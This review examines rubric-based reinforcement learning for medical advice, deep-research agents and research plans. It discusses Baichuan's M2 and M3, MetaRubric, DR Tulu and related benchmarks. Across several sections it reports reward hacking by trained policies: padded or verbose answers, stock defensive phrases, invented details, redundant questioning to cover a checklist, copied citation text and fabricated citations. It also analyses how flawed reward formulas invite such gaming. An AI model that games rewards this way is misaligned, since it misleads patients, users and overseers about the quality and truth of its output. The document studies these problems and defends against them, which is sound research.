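At a removal rate of 50%, Block Dropout beat independent removal by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six combinations of subject and model size that Yang and colleagues report. But nearly every figure comes from a single run, and scores varied a lot in the one setting they repeated, where two 4B medical runs with independent removal scored 26.2 and 23.1. The table above uses the 26.2, which is 3 points better than no dropout, while 23.1 is slightly worse than no dropout. Block Dropout's 2.8-point lead comes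 from comparing it with the 23.1. An earlier pair of runs would have put Block Dropout 1.1 points behind. The 7-point gain in science at 8B is much larger than this variation between runs, but none of the medical gains is.

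## Training models to give medical advice

Most of the medical runs described so far trained a small research model to answer one message. Baichuan, a Chinese company, used rubrics to train models that also question a patient over many turns, and has published two technical reports. *Baichuan-M2* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers a 32-billion-parameter model built on an open Qwen model. *Baichuan-M3* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers its 235-billion-parameter successor and describes how the first model gamed its rubrics.

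### Rubrics that doctors choose and a model expands

Baichuan drew its prompts from anonymised patient records, from textbooks and guidelines, and from invented tasks such as writing ward notes. Rubrics that a language model wrote alone were too uniform and sometimes missed the main point of a case, so for M2 the company brought in its own clinicians:

1. Medical experts decide what to assess, such as diagnosis, treatment, communication and ethics.
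2. A language model writes many candidate criteria for each prompt.
3. Clinicians pick the criteria that suit the case and give each a whole-number weight from −10 to 10.
4. Language models expand these examples into a larger set, and Baichuan trains a smaller model on it to write rubrics during reinforcement learning.

On 100 test cases, the trained rubric writer agreed with the clinicians 92.7% of the time. This test was lenient. The clinicians chose from criteria that a model had written, and GPT-4.1 judged agreement, counting two criteria as a match if they assessed the same aspect of the answer. For the bicarbonate patient, a criterion requiring 150 mEq could match one requiring 780 mEq.

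M2's rubrics depended only on the question, and *Baichuan-M3* reports that the policy learned to exploit them with long answers, defensive stock phrases and invented details. For M3, Baichuan kept a fixed core rubric and added criteria based on the policy's own answers. A model looks for high-scoring answers with hidden defects and drafts criteria that penalize those defects, and human experts review the drafts. Baichuan adds a criterion only if many answers violate it, and removes it once almost none do.

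The expert review is a useful safeguard, but Baichuan doesn't report the number of added criteria or the results of a run without them, so we can't tell how much they helped.

### Consultations with a simulated patient

In M2's training, a language model plays the patient from a script that combines a medical record with a personality type and a social background. A patient who is short of money may refuse an expensive treatment. A second component checks the patient's replies against the record to keep the patient from inventing symptoms or volunteering facts the doctor hasn't asked about. A third decides when the conversation ends. The system takes a segment of the dialogue, writes a rubric for that point in the conversation, and uses it to reward the policy's next reply.

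M3 learns the whole consultation in four stages: questioning the patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests and making the final diagnosis. Each stage has its own reward, and only transcripts that score well enough go on to the next. Baichuan made the simulated patients more passive because those who took the initiative made the simulations unstable. In a quarter of cases, M3 instead joins a conversation partway through and must respond to an anxious question from the patient. M3 has therefore practised mostly on patients who answer what they are asked, which may not prepare it well for people who ramble or change the subject.

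With a single reward for the whole conversation, the policy learned to ask redundant questions, which raised its coverage of the checklist. Baichuan's remedy reduces the reward for individual exchanges. For exchange *j* in a conversation with reward *R*, the advantage is

$$A_j = \frac{\lambda_j R - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where λ is 1 for a faultless exchange, about 0.1 for a severe fault such as a repeated question, and about 0.9 for stiff phrasing. The mean and standard deviation come from the group's rewards before any reduction. Suppose *R* is 0.7, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.1. A faultless exchange gets +1.0, a stiff one +0.3 and a repeated question −5.3. The update discourages the repeated question and still reinforces the good parts of the same conversation.

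Baichuan compared penalising each exchange separately with applying a single repetition penalty to the whole conversation. The single penalty reduced repetition but made the questioning disjointed. Separate penalties also reduced repetition and kept the questioning coherent, according to ratings by GPT-5. Safety risks are among the faults that can trigger a reduction, but the report doesn't give their λ.

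### Safety against completeness

M3 combines its criteria with the formula that awards points for avoided faults. In the invented rubric for a feverish two-month-old, sending the baby to a doctor today earns 10 points, two useful extras earn 5 and 3, and suggesting a wait has a penalty of 9. A reply that only sends the baby to a doctor gets (10 + 9)/27, or 0.704. A reply that meets all three positive criteria but also suggests waiting gets 18/27, or 0.667. The safer reply scores higher only because the penalty is larger than the 8 points for the extras. The balance between safety and completeness therefore depends on the clinicians' exact weights, and neither report publishes their distribution.

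In M2, the judge also often read penalty items backwards, so Baichuan wrote separate judge prompts for positive and negative criteria. *Baichuan-M2* doesn't report how often the judge made this mistake.

M2's policy also earned its last few rubric points by adding rare clinical details, which raised the risk of false claims. For M3, Baichuan added a fact checker. A small model splits each answer into separate claims, and a second model searches guidelines and other medical sources and labels each claim supported, refuted or uncertain. Stored results eventually cover about 80% of the lookups, because rollouts for the same question repeat many claims. The store matches claims by similar meaning, and Baichuan acknowledges that it can treat claims with slightly different doses as the same. Baichuan relies on a later step to correct this, but that step also groups claims by similarity, so it may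 not help much.

Deducting the share of false claims from the reward invites two tricks: padding the answer with trivial truths, or writing less. M3 merges paraphrased claims to limit padding. To keep the policy from becoming too cautious, it makes the deduction depend on the rubric score:

$$r = r_{\text{rubric}} - \sigma\big(50\,(r_{\text{rubric}} - 0.85)\big) \times s$$

Here *s* is the weighted share of claims that are refuted or uncertain, and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. Almost none of the deduction applies at a rubric score of 0.75, half applies at 0.85, and nearly all applies at 0.95. The aim is for the policy to learn medicine first and then learn to avoid refuted or uncertain claims.

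The formula can give a higher reward to an answer that is worse on the rubric and no more truthful. If a fifth of the claims in each answer are bad, an answer with a rubric score of 0.80 gets a reward of 0.785, while one with a score of 0.90 gets 0.715, so GRPO would favour the first. This can happen whenever *s*, the share of bad claims, is above 0.08. Without fact checking in training, M3's share was about 0.083 on HealthBench answers, so the problem could have affected many rollouts. The formula also barely penalises a dangerous false claim in an answer with a low rubric score.

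### What Baichuan's models scored

| Model | HealthBench | Refuted claims | Uncertain claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2 | 60.1 | 5.73% | 5.43% |
| M3 without fact checking | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
| M3 | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% |

Fact checking roughly halved the bad claims and lowered the HealthBench score by 1.1 points. The test used a more careful version of the same checker, so part of the drop in bad claims may come from the policy learning to phrase claims in ways that this checker misses. Baichuan calls the remaining errors predominantly "honest errors", meaning that they match the model's internal knowledge, but it reports a share of only 44.9%.

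On HealthBench's hard subset, Baichuan's M2 scored 34.7 and its M3 scored 44.4, ahead of GPT-5.2 at 42.0. Baichuan presents M3's score as a record, although it reported a score of 46.2 for GPT-5 in its M2 report. M3 has seven times as many parameters as M2, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the new rubrics.

Baichuan's own test, ScanBench, simulates 303 consultations, each with a checklist of 20 to 35 things to ask about. GPT-4.1 checks which ones the model or physician covers. M3 scored 74.9 on questioning, more than 20 points above attending physicians with at least five years' experience. It scored 75.8 on identifying urgent risks, compared with 40.1 for the physicians. A long checklist favours a model trained on clinical checklists over an experienced doctor, who may skip questions that wouldn't change the decision. The report doesn't include the physicians' opinion of M3's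 consultations.

### Questions that test whether the content is there

M3's fact checker examines the claims in an answer, while *MetaRubric* deals with judges giving credit for things the answer leaves out. In its main example, a patient with a stent asks how often to have check-ups and whether that varies by region. One criterion requires the reply to ask where the patient lives. The reply only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still gives it full credit.

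To see how common this is, the researchers took 1,000 rollouts in which a judge had credited a criterion. GPT-5.5 removed everything the criterion required and left the generic remarks. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead removed the generic remarks and kept the required content, the two judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively.

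In the new method, the judge gives the answer three scores on each criterion, for whether it satisfies the criterion, contains the required content and has supporting evidence. Only the lowest score counts. Each prompt also has a second version with one fact changed, such as the patient's age, and the rubric adjusted to match, so a generic answer is less likely to do well on both.

The auxiliary questions check the policy's answer without a judge. Before training, a model breaks the reference answer and notes for each case into separate facts and writes a four-option question about each fact. In one HealthBench case, a clinician wants a message telling the patient to come back if symptoms don't improve within another 2–3 days. The question is about what timing the message should give, and the wrong options include 5–7 days. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, reads the policy's answer and picks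 an option without seeing the case. If the answer only tells the patient to come back "if needed", Qwen3-1.7B has no basis for choosing.

For training, the researchers keep only questions that the reader gets wrong without the policy's answer. The reward adds 0.3 times the reader's weighted share of correct choices to the rubric score. This detects missing facts with little compute. But the questions cover only facts in the reference material, so they can't penalise harmful additions. A policy could also learn to list facts in whatever form suits the reader.

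The method also revises the wording of criteria during training and raises the weights of groups of criteria that the policy often fails. The weights start at 4 for a nice-to-have item and 8 for a contraindication (something the answer must not recommend), so two nice-to-have items can offset one piece of contraindicated advice.

The table gives scores on the accuracy criteria of HealthBench's hard subset. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

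| Policy | Untrained | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.8 | 10.6 | 13.3 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.2 | 7.2 | 9.7 | 10.3 |
| Gemma-e2b | 11.2 | 13.1 | 14.9 | 15.7 |

Changing the training algorithm gave most of the same gain, and each figure comes from one run. *MetaRubric* beat GRPO by 6.0 to 20.4 points on PubMedQA, where answers are yes, no or maybe and can be checked without a judge, but the researchers wrote no auxiliary questions for that test.

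They also didn't run a version without the questions. The nearest evidence is a version that kept the questions, the three-part scoring and the paired prompts but froze the rubric. It scored about 9.9 with Qwen3-4B, slightly below plain GRPO, so the questions don't seem to raise the score much by themselves. They do improve the reader's accuracy, which the training rewarded directly, but the gain was modest, at 3.2 to 5.7 points over GRPO on the three tests that used the questions.

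### What a HealthBench gain can come from

A policy can score higher on HealthBench by learning more medicine or by learning what the benchmark's criteria usually reward. M2's training used the same range of criterion weights as HealthBench and a similar form of grading. *MetaRubric* trained on HealthBench conversations outside the hard subset, with the physicians' own criteria. Some of what a policy learns this way is useful, such as asking for missing context. But its HealthBench score is weak evidence of how well it would do under other physicians' criteria.

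The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy trained on RubricHub scored 69.3 on HealthBench, above M3's 65.1. If the two teams ran the test in the same way, the Qwen3 model did better with a seventeenth of M3's parameters and no fact checker, though it seems unlikely to have more medical knowledge. M2 beat most closed models on HealthBench's hard subset but only roughly matched them on the consensus criteria.

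Length is another possible source of gains. *Baichuan-M2* notes that policies trained on rubrics tend to "cover everything", and its reward includes a bonus for short answers:

$$r_{\text{length}} = \frac{4}{\sqrt{\text{length}}}$$

The bonus is 0.1 for an answer of 1,600 tokens and 0.2 for one of 400 tokens. It applies only when the group's rubric scores are already high and the answer scores well within the group. Answers became shorter while HealthBench scores kept rising, although Baichuan later listed verbosity among M2's tricks. Neither report adjusts its HealthBench scores for length.

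The choice of judges could also contribute. GPT-4.1 is HealthBench's usual grader, and Baichuan used it to check M2's rubric writer and to score ScanBench. Baichuan doesn't identify the judge it used in training. *MetaRubric* used GPT-5.4-mini in training and GPT-5.5 in testing, so the test judge was stronger but came from the same developer.

### What clinicians have compared

Baichuan had medical experts compare M2 with GPT-OSS-120B on 57 difficult cases from hospital meetings where several specialties discuss a patient. The experts preferred M2's communication in 67% of evaluations, its examinations in 45%, its diagnoses in 43%, its treatment in 37% and its safety in 34%. M2 was still ahead of GPT-OSS-120B on safety, so at least 32% of the safety comparisons were ties. M2's advantage was largest in readability and structure, which are easy to improve, and smallest in areas where a mistake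 could hurt the patient.

The report doesn't state whether the experts knew which model had written each answer. Baichuan also misreads one published pair of answers, in which a junior doctor asks whether to raise a pregnant patient's insulin from 16 to 20 units. Baichuan faults GPT-OSS-120B for ignoring the risk of low blood sugar, but that model's answer warns about it several times and gives thresholds for lowering the dose. M2's answer recommends 18 units, and GPT-OSS-120B's recommends 18 to 20.

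Neither Baichuan's reports nor *MetaRubric* includes a clearly blinded rating by clinicians or a test in live consultations. A blinded comparison of M3 with and without its rubric training, on real patients' questions, would be far more informative than another HealthBench score.

Tests on real cases can also reveal faults that a correct answer hides. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research site, reports on CliniCARE-Bench, in which 16 AI systems worked through 750 real patient cases. Every system committed to an answer more often than the evidence allowed. Up to one in five correct verdicts relied on an investigation that the case writers had explicitly prohibited.

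### When a missing item can do harm

Under most medical rubrics, replies lose a few points for leaving something out, but when someone is thinking about suicide, a single omission can matter more than everything else in the reply. Scale AI's *DistressBench* (2026) has 718 simulated cases in 23 subcategories of suicide and self-harm. Of these, 299 have one exchange and 419 have several, nearly always three. Licensed clinicians wrote the rubrics, and each case also has a reference answer. The benchmark scores how the model responds to the person's distress, so a stock refusal isn't enough.

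Suppose a user who has lost a job writes that everyone would be better off without them. A reply could be kind, accurate and helpful about finding work, yet never ask whether the person is thinking about suicide. A penalty item can't easily catch this because the reply's only fault is an omission. Fact checking and penalties for padding would miss it too. The rubric has to name each necessary action: asking directly about suicidal thoughts, finding out whether the person is in immediate danger, and offering a way to reach urgent help. In a weighted sum, kindness and job advice could still make up for a missing question, so these criteria are good candidates for a gate.

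The necessary actions also depend on which risks are present. *K-Bench* (2026), a mental health benchmark developed with clinicians and people with lived experience, has 47 questions. The first 20 are repeated for each active risk, such as suicide, self-harm, substance misuse or domestic violence, so a conversation with one risk gets 47 ratings and one with two risks gets 67. A rubric written only from the opening message could miss a risk that the user mentions later.

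Longer conversations also need a rule for combining the scores of individual turns. If a model scores 1 on two turns and 0 on the third, the average is 0.67 and the minimum is 0. *DistressBench* compared several scoring rules with clinicians' labels, and also found that clinicians' safety labels for individual turns were unreliable. Methods like M3's reduce the reward for a single exchange when a model detects a safety risk, and it is hard to verify those detections without reliable clinician labels.

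The benchmark's ranking of models hardly changed when all criteria had equal weight or when a different panel of judges graded the replies, but it was sensitive to reply length. Training on such rubrics could therefore produce long answers, as in general medicine, and someone in a crisis may not read them.

Mpathic, a company that tests AI models for dangerous replies, ran a separate benchmark with 300 role plays by 50 licensed clinicians. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), leading chatbots mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but struggled when the risk was subtle or emerged over a long conversation. GeekWire reports that, according to Mpathic, the chatbots often recognised distress but didn't respond as well as a clinician would consider adequate. A rubric that consists mainly of penalties would give such replies nearly full marks.

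## DR Tulu and the rewarding of long research reports

A deep research agent is a language model that searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a report with citations. Its reports make many more claims than a medical reply. On one set of scientific questions, OpenAI's Deep Research averaged about 80 citations per report, and a grader would have to check them all. *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) lists six ways a report can succeed or fail, including factual support, handling of contradictions and honest uncertainty, and notes that their importance varies with the question.

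Search results also change between runs. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, sent 100 queries to Google twice. On average, the two sets of top ten results shared 7.7 entries when the searches were a short time apart and 6.0 when they were a week apart. Rollouts for the same prompt can therefore rest on different evidence. When GPT-4.1 researched and answered the same HealthBench questions twice, the two answers' scores differed by about 17 points.

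### How well judges grade reports

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, 2025) took more than 2,800 hours of human work to produce 101 research requests and 2,593 criteria, or about 28 hours per request. One person drafted each request and its criteria, a second reviewed them until both agreed, and a third made a final check. The contributors all had strong technical backgrounds but weren't specialists in each subject, so a rubric on a historical question may reflect what a careful reader wants more than what a historian would look for.

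The criteria fall into six types:

- **Explicit requirements**: what the user requested
- **Implicit requirements**: what an informed reader would expect anyway, such as the side effects of a treatment
- **Synthesis**: connecting sources instead of listing them
- **References**: citations that are relevant and support the claims
- **Communication**: clarity, organisation and tone
- **Instruction following**: format, tone and exclusions

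Weights run from −5 to +5, and those of 4 or 5 in either direction mark mandatory criteria.

Nine annotators and three models graded the same 303 reports. With yes/no verdicts, the models' macro-F1 against the annotators was 0.72 to 0.76. With a third verdict, "partially satisfied", it fell to between 0.53 and 0.57. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity, although some of the drop comes from the measure, because chance agreement is lower with three verdicts than with two. Adding short examples to the criteria raised agreement by about 3 points. Having a model expand and rephrase the criteria lowered it by about 20 points, from 0.76 to 0.56 in the best case, which the researchers attribute to changes in meaning.

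In November 2025, Gemini Deep Research met 67.7% of the weighted criteria with partial credit, OpenAI's agent met 66.4% and Perplexity's met 56.6%. These scores are for early agents and are a poor guide to current ones. Missed implicit requirements and weak synthesis made up 45–50% of the failures. Gemini scored higher than Perplexity even though its citations were less accurate. It averaged 111 citations per report with 81% accuracy, or about 21 bad ones, while Perplexity averaged 31 with 90% accuracy, or about 3 bad ones.

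Newer work has started to test the graders themselves, including *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), which measures how well reward models pick the best of several reports. Its correct answers come from existing rubrics and model judges, and people removed only the answers they completely disagreed with. A reward model with the same biases as those judges would therefore do well on it.

### Criteria written from search results

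Shao and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI, the University of Washington and other institutions, trained DR Tulu-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, directly on long reports. It can search the web, open pages and search paragraphs of scientific papers. It marks the exact passage each claim is based on, so a judge doesn't have to read a whole web page to check the claim.

Training uses two sets of criteria, one that lasts and one that changes:

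1. Before training, the system searches the web or a paper database with the user's question. GPT-4.1-mini reads the top ten results and writes the lasting criteria.
2. At each training step, the policy researches and writes eight reports per prompt.
3. GPT-4.1 reads the question, the eight reports with their search results, and the existing criteria. It proposes up to five new ones.
4. GPT-4.1-mini gives each report 0, 0.5 or 1 on every criterion, and GRPO updates the policy.
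5. The system discards any evolving criterion on which all eight reports scored the same. Of the rest, it keeps the five whose scores vary most.

The lasting criteria stay in the rubric throughout. For about 4,000 prompts borrowed from *Rubrics as Rewards*, the existing rubrics take their place.

The search makes the criteria more specific. A model without search tends to write "discusses benchmarks", which a report can satisfy by mentioning the topic. With search results it can write "mentions benchmarks A and B". Only 22% of the criteria written without search stated a specific fact, compared with 56% of the search-based ones and 52% of the evolving ones. A version of GPT-4o with web search gave the evolving criteria a perfect score for factual accuracy, against 0.94 for those written without search. It was told to ignore facts it couldn't verify, so some of the facts in the evolving criteria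 may still be wrong.

The prompt for the lasting criteria instructs the model to combine several precise requirements in each one. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges often give full credit when an answer meets only part of such a criterion. The half-point verdict lets the judge give partial credit instead, but the results from *ResearchRubrics* suggest that judges and people often disagree about when to use it.

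### Rules for faults the policy has shown

Some evolving criteria are positive, such as including a relevant fact that only one rollout's search found. Others are negative and describe faults in the reports, including attempts to exploit the reward. For example, a policy can raise its citation score by copying retrieved text word for word, and a negative criterion can penalise that.

Shao and colleagues illustrate this with a small experiment, training Qwen3-8B on a single prompt that asked for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation (having a model look up documents before it answers). The only starting criterion was that the survey mention the first paper on the subject. Some rollouts contained Python code, which this criterion did not penalize. With evolving criteria, the criteria came to include a rule against irrelevant code, and code became rarer than in a run with the fixed criterion.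 The experiment covers one behavior on one prompt, so it shows that the mechanism can work but not how often it does.

Keeping the criteria whose scores vary most can leave out rare but serious faults. If four of the eight reports meet a criterion, the standard deviation of its scores is 0.5. If only one report makes a dangerous false claim, the standard deviation for a rule against that claim is about 0.33. With only five places, that rule could lose out to a criterion about layout. A negative rule also drops out once it succeeds, because its scores no longer vary when no report breaks it. The fault can then return and go unpenalized until GPT-4.1 notices it again.

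### A separate reward for citations

The citation reward starts by splitting the report into claims. For each claim with a citation, the judge scores how well the cited passages support it (1, 0.5 or 0) and whether they are relevant (1 or 0). For a claim without a citation, the judge decides whether it needed one. The claim's score is the F1, or harmonic mean, of support and relevance:

| Claim | Support | Relevance | F1 |
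|---|---|---|---|
| Cited, passage fully supports it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cited, passage partly supports it | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cited, passage is off the topic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Not cited, needs a citation | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Not cited, needs none | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The reward combines the average with a check that each cited passage is among those the policy actually retrieved:

$$r_{\text{cite}} = 0.6 \times \text{mean F1} + 0.4 \times \text{share of citations that exist}$$

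A report with these five claims and no invented citations gets 0.6 × 0.533 + 0.4 = 0.72. A report with only off-topic citations still gets 0.4, and every sentence of common knowledge that needs no source raises the average.

The existence check is the only part that a program can do exactly. It targets fabricated citations, a problem that seems to start before reinforcement learning. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) measured them at successive stages of training and found that they rose steeply from the base model to the fine-tuned one, then changed little.

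The judge's part is less certain. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) built a test from 624 pairs of claims and citations, each judged on the source's relevance and its factual support for the claim. Judges disagreed about relevance on 263 pairs (42%) and about support on 115 (18%), and people settled these cases. If DR Tulu's judge has the same difficulty, the relevance score is the noisier half of each claim's F1. The paper also cites a finding that factual support falls by about 42% as agents go from 2 to 150 tool calls, so longer research may produce less reliable citations.

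Two smaller rewards cover the format of the answer and the number of searches, with full marks for three searches. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a later project with a similar mix of rewards, weights the rubric at 0.5, format and citations at 0.2 each, and searching at 0.1.

### What DR Tulu scored

Training began with fine-tuning on about 16,000 examples of research, most of them from GPT-5. Reinforcement learning then ran for 4,000 steps over 70 days, using about 9,000 prompts that all called for long answers. Limits on calls to outside services slowed it more than a shortage of processors did. The project ran out of web search credits several times, so in some rollouts the search tool returned only errors, but the policy kept improving overall.

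The results below come from the version of the paper published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. SQAv2 tests answers about scientific literature and scores their citations separately. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* describes the other two research benchmarks. ResearchQA has questions from 75 fields and criteria drawn partly from survey articles, and DeepResearchBench has 100 tasks in 22 domains.

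| System | SQAv2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with the same tools | 57.2 | 5.9 | 46.3 | 18.2 | 31.9 |
| DR Tulu, fine-tuned only | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 | 53.9 |
| DR Tulu, final | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch, 30B | 46.5 | 46.2 | 66.7 | 40.6 | 50.0 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.6 | 53.8 | 79.2 | 46.9 | 64.9 |
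| GPT-5 with search | 74.8 | 59.5 | 78.2 | 50.7 | 65.8 |

DR Tulu matches much larger systems at a price of about $0.002 per SQAv2 question, compared with $1.80 for OpenAI Deep Research. But its lead over OpenAI's agent comes entirely from SQAv2, and it trails slightly on the other three tests. The SQAv2 gap comes mainly from citations, since the two score almost the same on content, at 92.4 and 91.5. Tongyi's model gives no citations and gets zero for that part of SQAv2. Without SQAv2, DR Tulu's lead over Tongyi's model shrinks from 15.6 points to 6.8.

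A second test had 47 questions on disease-causing gene variants, with answers that medical experts had already determined. GPT-5 and Gemini gave the expected answer more often than DR Tulu, which was competitive on the quality of its evidence. However, one published judge prompt for checking claims against cited pages is quite lenient. Under this prompt, if only a page's title is available, the judge should count the claim as supported when the title suggests that the paper is relevant.

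### How much the evolving criteria added

Fine-tuning on GPT-5's examples accounted for 22 points of DR Tulu's gain, and reinforcement learning added another 11.7. The evolving criteria, the method's most distinctive feature, account for a fairly small part of the result. Removing them lowered scores by up to 2 points on three of the benchmarks, and the gap widened as training went on.

The effect of the lasting criteria is harder to isolate. Shao and colleagues trained an earlier fine-tuned model for 500 steps with three kinds of fixed rubric. The average score rose from 54.7 to 54.8 with one generic rubric, 55.6 with rubrics written without search and 56.7 with search-based rubrics. Nearly all of these gains came from SQAv2. ResearchQA scores fell with every kind of rubric, and DeepResearchBench scores fell or stayed level. The citation reward was normally active in this early phase, so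 it could explain much of the SQAv2 gain.

The DR Tulu paper argues that citations weren't the cause, because a run that dropped the citation reward at step 650 scored 61.2 at step 1,300, against 60.6 for a run that kept it. But both runs had trained with the reward for the first 650 steps. In the main run, the researchers also turned it off at step 650 to save time, then turned it back on at step 3,350 because the citations had got worse. That suggests the reward does matter over a longer run.

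Using a weak judge lowered scores surprisingly little. With Qwen3-8B as both judge and writer of criteria, the average score after 1,000 steps was 58.3, compared with 59.6 using the GPT-4.1 models. However, the training reward could be badly misleading, as a policy that skipped fine-tuning reached a higher reward than DR Tulu but did much worse on the benchmarks. All these scores come from model judges, so they don't measure how useful a researcher would find the reports.

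### Citations that have to lead to the answer

DR Tulu's citation reward treats each claim separately, so a report could earn reward by citing many true but irrelevant facts. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) links the claims together with a method called CaRR (citation-aware rubric rewards). CaRR applies to difficult search questions with one short answer, which a judge can compare with a reference.

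Suppose a question asks for a novelist who was born in the same town as a certain chess champion and won a prize for a book about a shipwreck. A model splits the question into three statements: the novelist was born in the town, the champion was born there, and the novelist won the prize. A statement counts only if it passes three checks:

1. The final response names every person and place in it.
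2. The pages that the response cites support it.
3. A chain of other supported statements connects it to the answer.

If the policy names the wrong champion and the wrong town, a cited page may still confirm that this champion was born in that town. The third check rejects the statement because nothing links that town to the novelist. The judge reads at most 20 cited pages, which stops the policy from citing everything it has seen.

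As in *LongTraceRL*, a correct answer earns 0.7 plus up to 0.3 for the rubric, and an incorrect answer earns nothing. A rollout that finds the novelist from the shipwreck prize alone meets one of the three rubric statements, so it gets 0.8 if another rollout met all three. A reward based only on the answer would give both rollouts 1.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four search benchmarks, when the agents could use up to 128,000 tokens of context:

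| Training | 4B policy | 30B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 30.3 | 37.6 |
| GRPO, answer only | 28.7 | 37.0 |
| GRPO with CaRR | 36.6 | 43.0 |

Training on the answer alone slightly lowered accuracy in this setting, though it helped when agents were limited to 64,000 tokens, as they were in training. These benchmarks have definite answers, so the gain is unlikely to come from learning what a rubric judge rewards. Zhang and colleagues also describe good results on open-ended reports. The reward can't be used unchanged for that task, because most reports have no single answer at the end of the chain.

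### Rubrics for research plans

A plan for future research has even less to check against, because the evidence that would settle its quality doesn't exist yet. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, used published papers in place of that evidence. At Meta, they had Llama 4 Maverick read each paper and write a research goal, a list of features that a good plan needs, and a reference solution. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the best version and cut its list to ten features. The machine learning dataset had 6,872 research goals for training.

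The policy is Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the judge is a frozen copy of the same model. The judge sees the rubric and the reference solution, which the policy doesn't. For each criterion, the judge checks the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines and lists any it breaks, for example by being vague, overlooking a flaw or costing too much. The criterion counts as met only if that list is empty. The reward is the share of criteria met, minus 1 if the plan exceeds 750 words. The length penalty was added because plans had grown much longer in early runs. The policy can still reason at any length before writing the plan.

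Goel and colleagues then recruited 25 machine learning experts for one of the larger human checks in this field. Three experts compared the plans for each of 100 goals, spending up to 45 minutes per comparison and 225 hours in total. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons. All three agreed on 33 goals, and they chose the trained model's plan for 31 of those. The average rating rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10.

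The trained model won 77.1% of comparisons on meeting the requirements and 72.5% on soundness, but only 43.7% on clarity and 36.4% on feasibility. Its plans were more thorough but needlessly complicated, probably because the judge was poor at detecting wasted effort. The judge rated the plans as more efficient as training went on, while Claude Sonnet 4 rated them as less efficient.

The overall gain also stopped holding up under Claude, the stronger grader, whose scores began to diverge from the judge's rising scores at about step 120. Later plans contained superfluous detail. The researchers used the checkpoint from step 100, so the experts judged a policy from before the worst of these problems. The researchers chose that stopping point using a stronger model's scores, which a laboratory training the strongest model available couldn't do.

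Outside machine learning, the only evidence is the scores of three frontier models, which rated the trained policies 12–22% higher in relative terms on medical papers and recent preprints. When the same kind of jury compared plans in the expert study, its agreement with the experts was only 0.297 (kappa). That may be enough to detect an average improvement, but it is a weak basis for judging any one plan. Nobody carried out the plans, so the study can't show that they would lead to better research.

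### Can a rubric reward truth?

A report can pass every check in DR Tulu's citation reward and still be false. Suppose someone requests a report on painkillers and blood thinners, and the policy finds a health blog that calls low doses of ibuprofen harmless for people on blood thinners. A report that repeats the claim and cites the blog earns the full citation reward for that claim, because the passage exists, is relevant and supports it. If the blog was also among the ten search results used to write the lasting criteria, the rubric might require the claim.

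Checking whether a claim is true takes at least one more step, judging whether its source is reliable. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, found no benchmark that follows the whole chain from a claim to its citation, the cited passage and the source's reliability. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for comparing reports, comes closer. Its judge gives two verdicts on each claim, one on whether the cited source supports it and one on whether all the available evidence does. The instructions forbid using extra sources to make up for a bad citation, so the two verdicts can differ. A reward could use the same two verdicts, though the second would require further searches for many claims in every rollout.

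A rubric can directly reward accuracy on the facts it lists. For example, "States that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding" is a correct criterion, and a report that says the opposite fails it. But DR Tulu's reports average about 36 citations on SQAv2, and its rubrics have far fewer criteria than that, so the citation check is the only test of most claims. The evolving criteria could help, because GPT-4.1 is given the search results of all eight rollouts and may detect contradictions between sources from different rollouts. Shao and colleagues don't measure how often this happens.

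Some newer training schemes separate these goals. *Thomson* (2026) uses queries and rubrics written by subject experts and rewards coverage, relevance and factuality separately, based on one list of claims extracted from the report. It also scores each sentence by whether removing it would change the advice, which should reduce the padding that a coverage reward encourages. Like Baichuan's fact checker, this kind of factuality reward depends on the quality of the sources it checks against.

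So far, the training evidence supports the claim that rubrics can teach a model to cover more and cite better, but it doesn't establish that they make its reports more truthful. DR Tulu's citation precision on SQAv2 rose from 65.3 to 90.5 during reinforcement learning. To test for truth, researchers could plant false but relevant pages among the search results and count how often the model repeats their false claims before and after training.

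## Meta's study of rubrics for academic writing

A judge can check a report's claims against its sources, but it can't check the quality of the writing that way. Experts also have trouble putting their standards into words. A researcher may see at once that an introduction drags and still be unable to write criteria that would identify others that do. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) at Meta therefore had a model search for criteria under which published human writing scores higher than a model's, instead of asking experts for criteria.

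### Judges that prefer the replacement

The team took computer science papers, removed one section (the abstract, introduction, related work or conclusion) and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. Without a length limit, models wrote sections two or three times as long as the originals, and longer sections tended to score higher. A judge then read the rest of the paper and both versions, and chose the better version. It judged each pair in both orders, and a version won only if the judge chose it both times.

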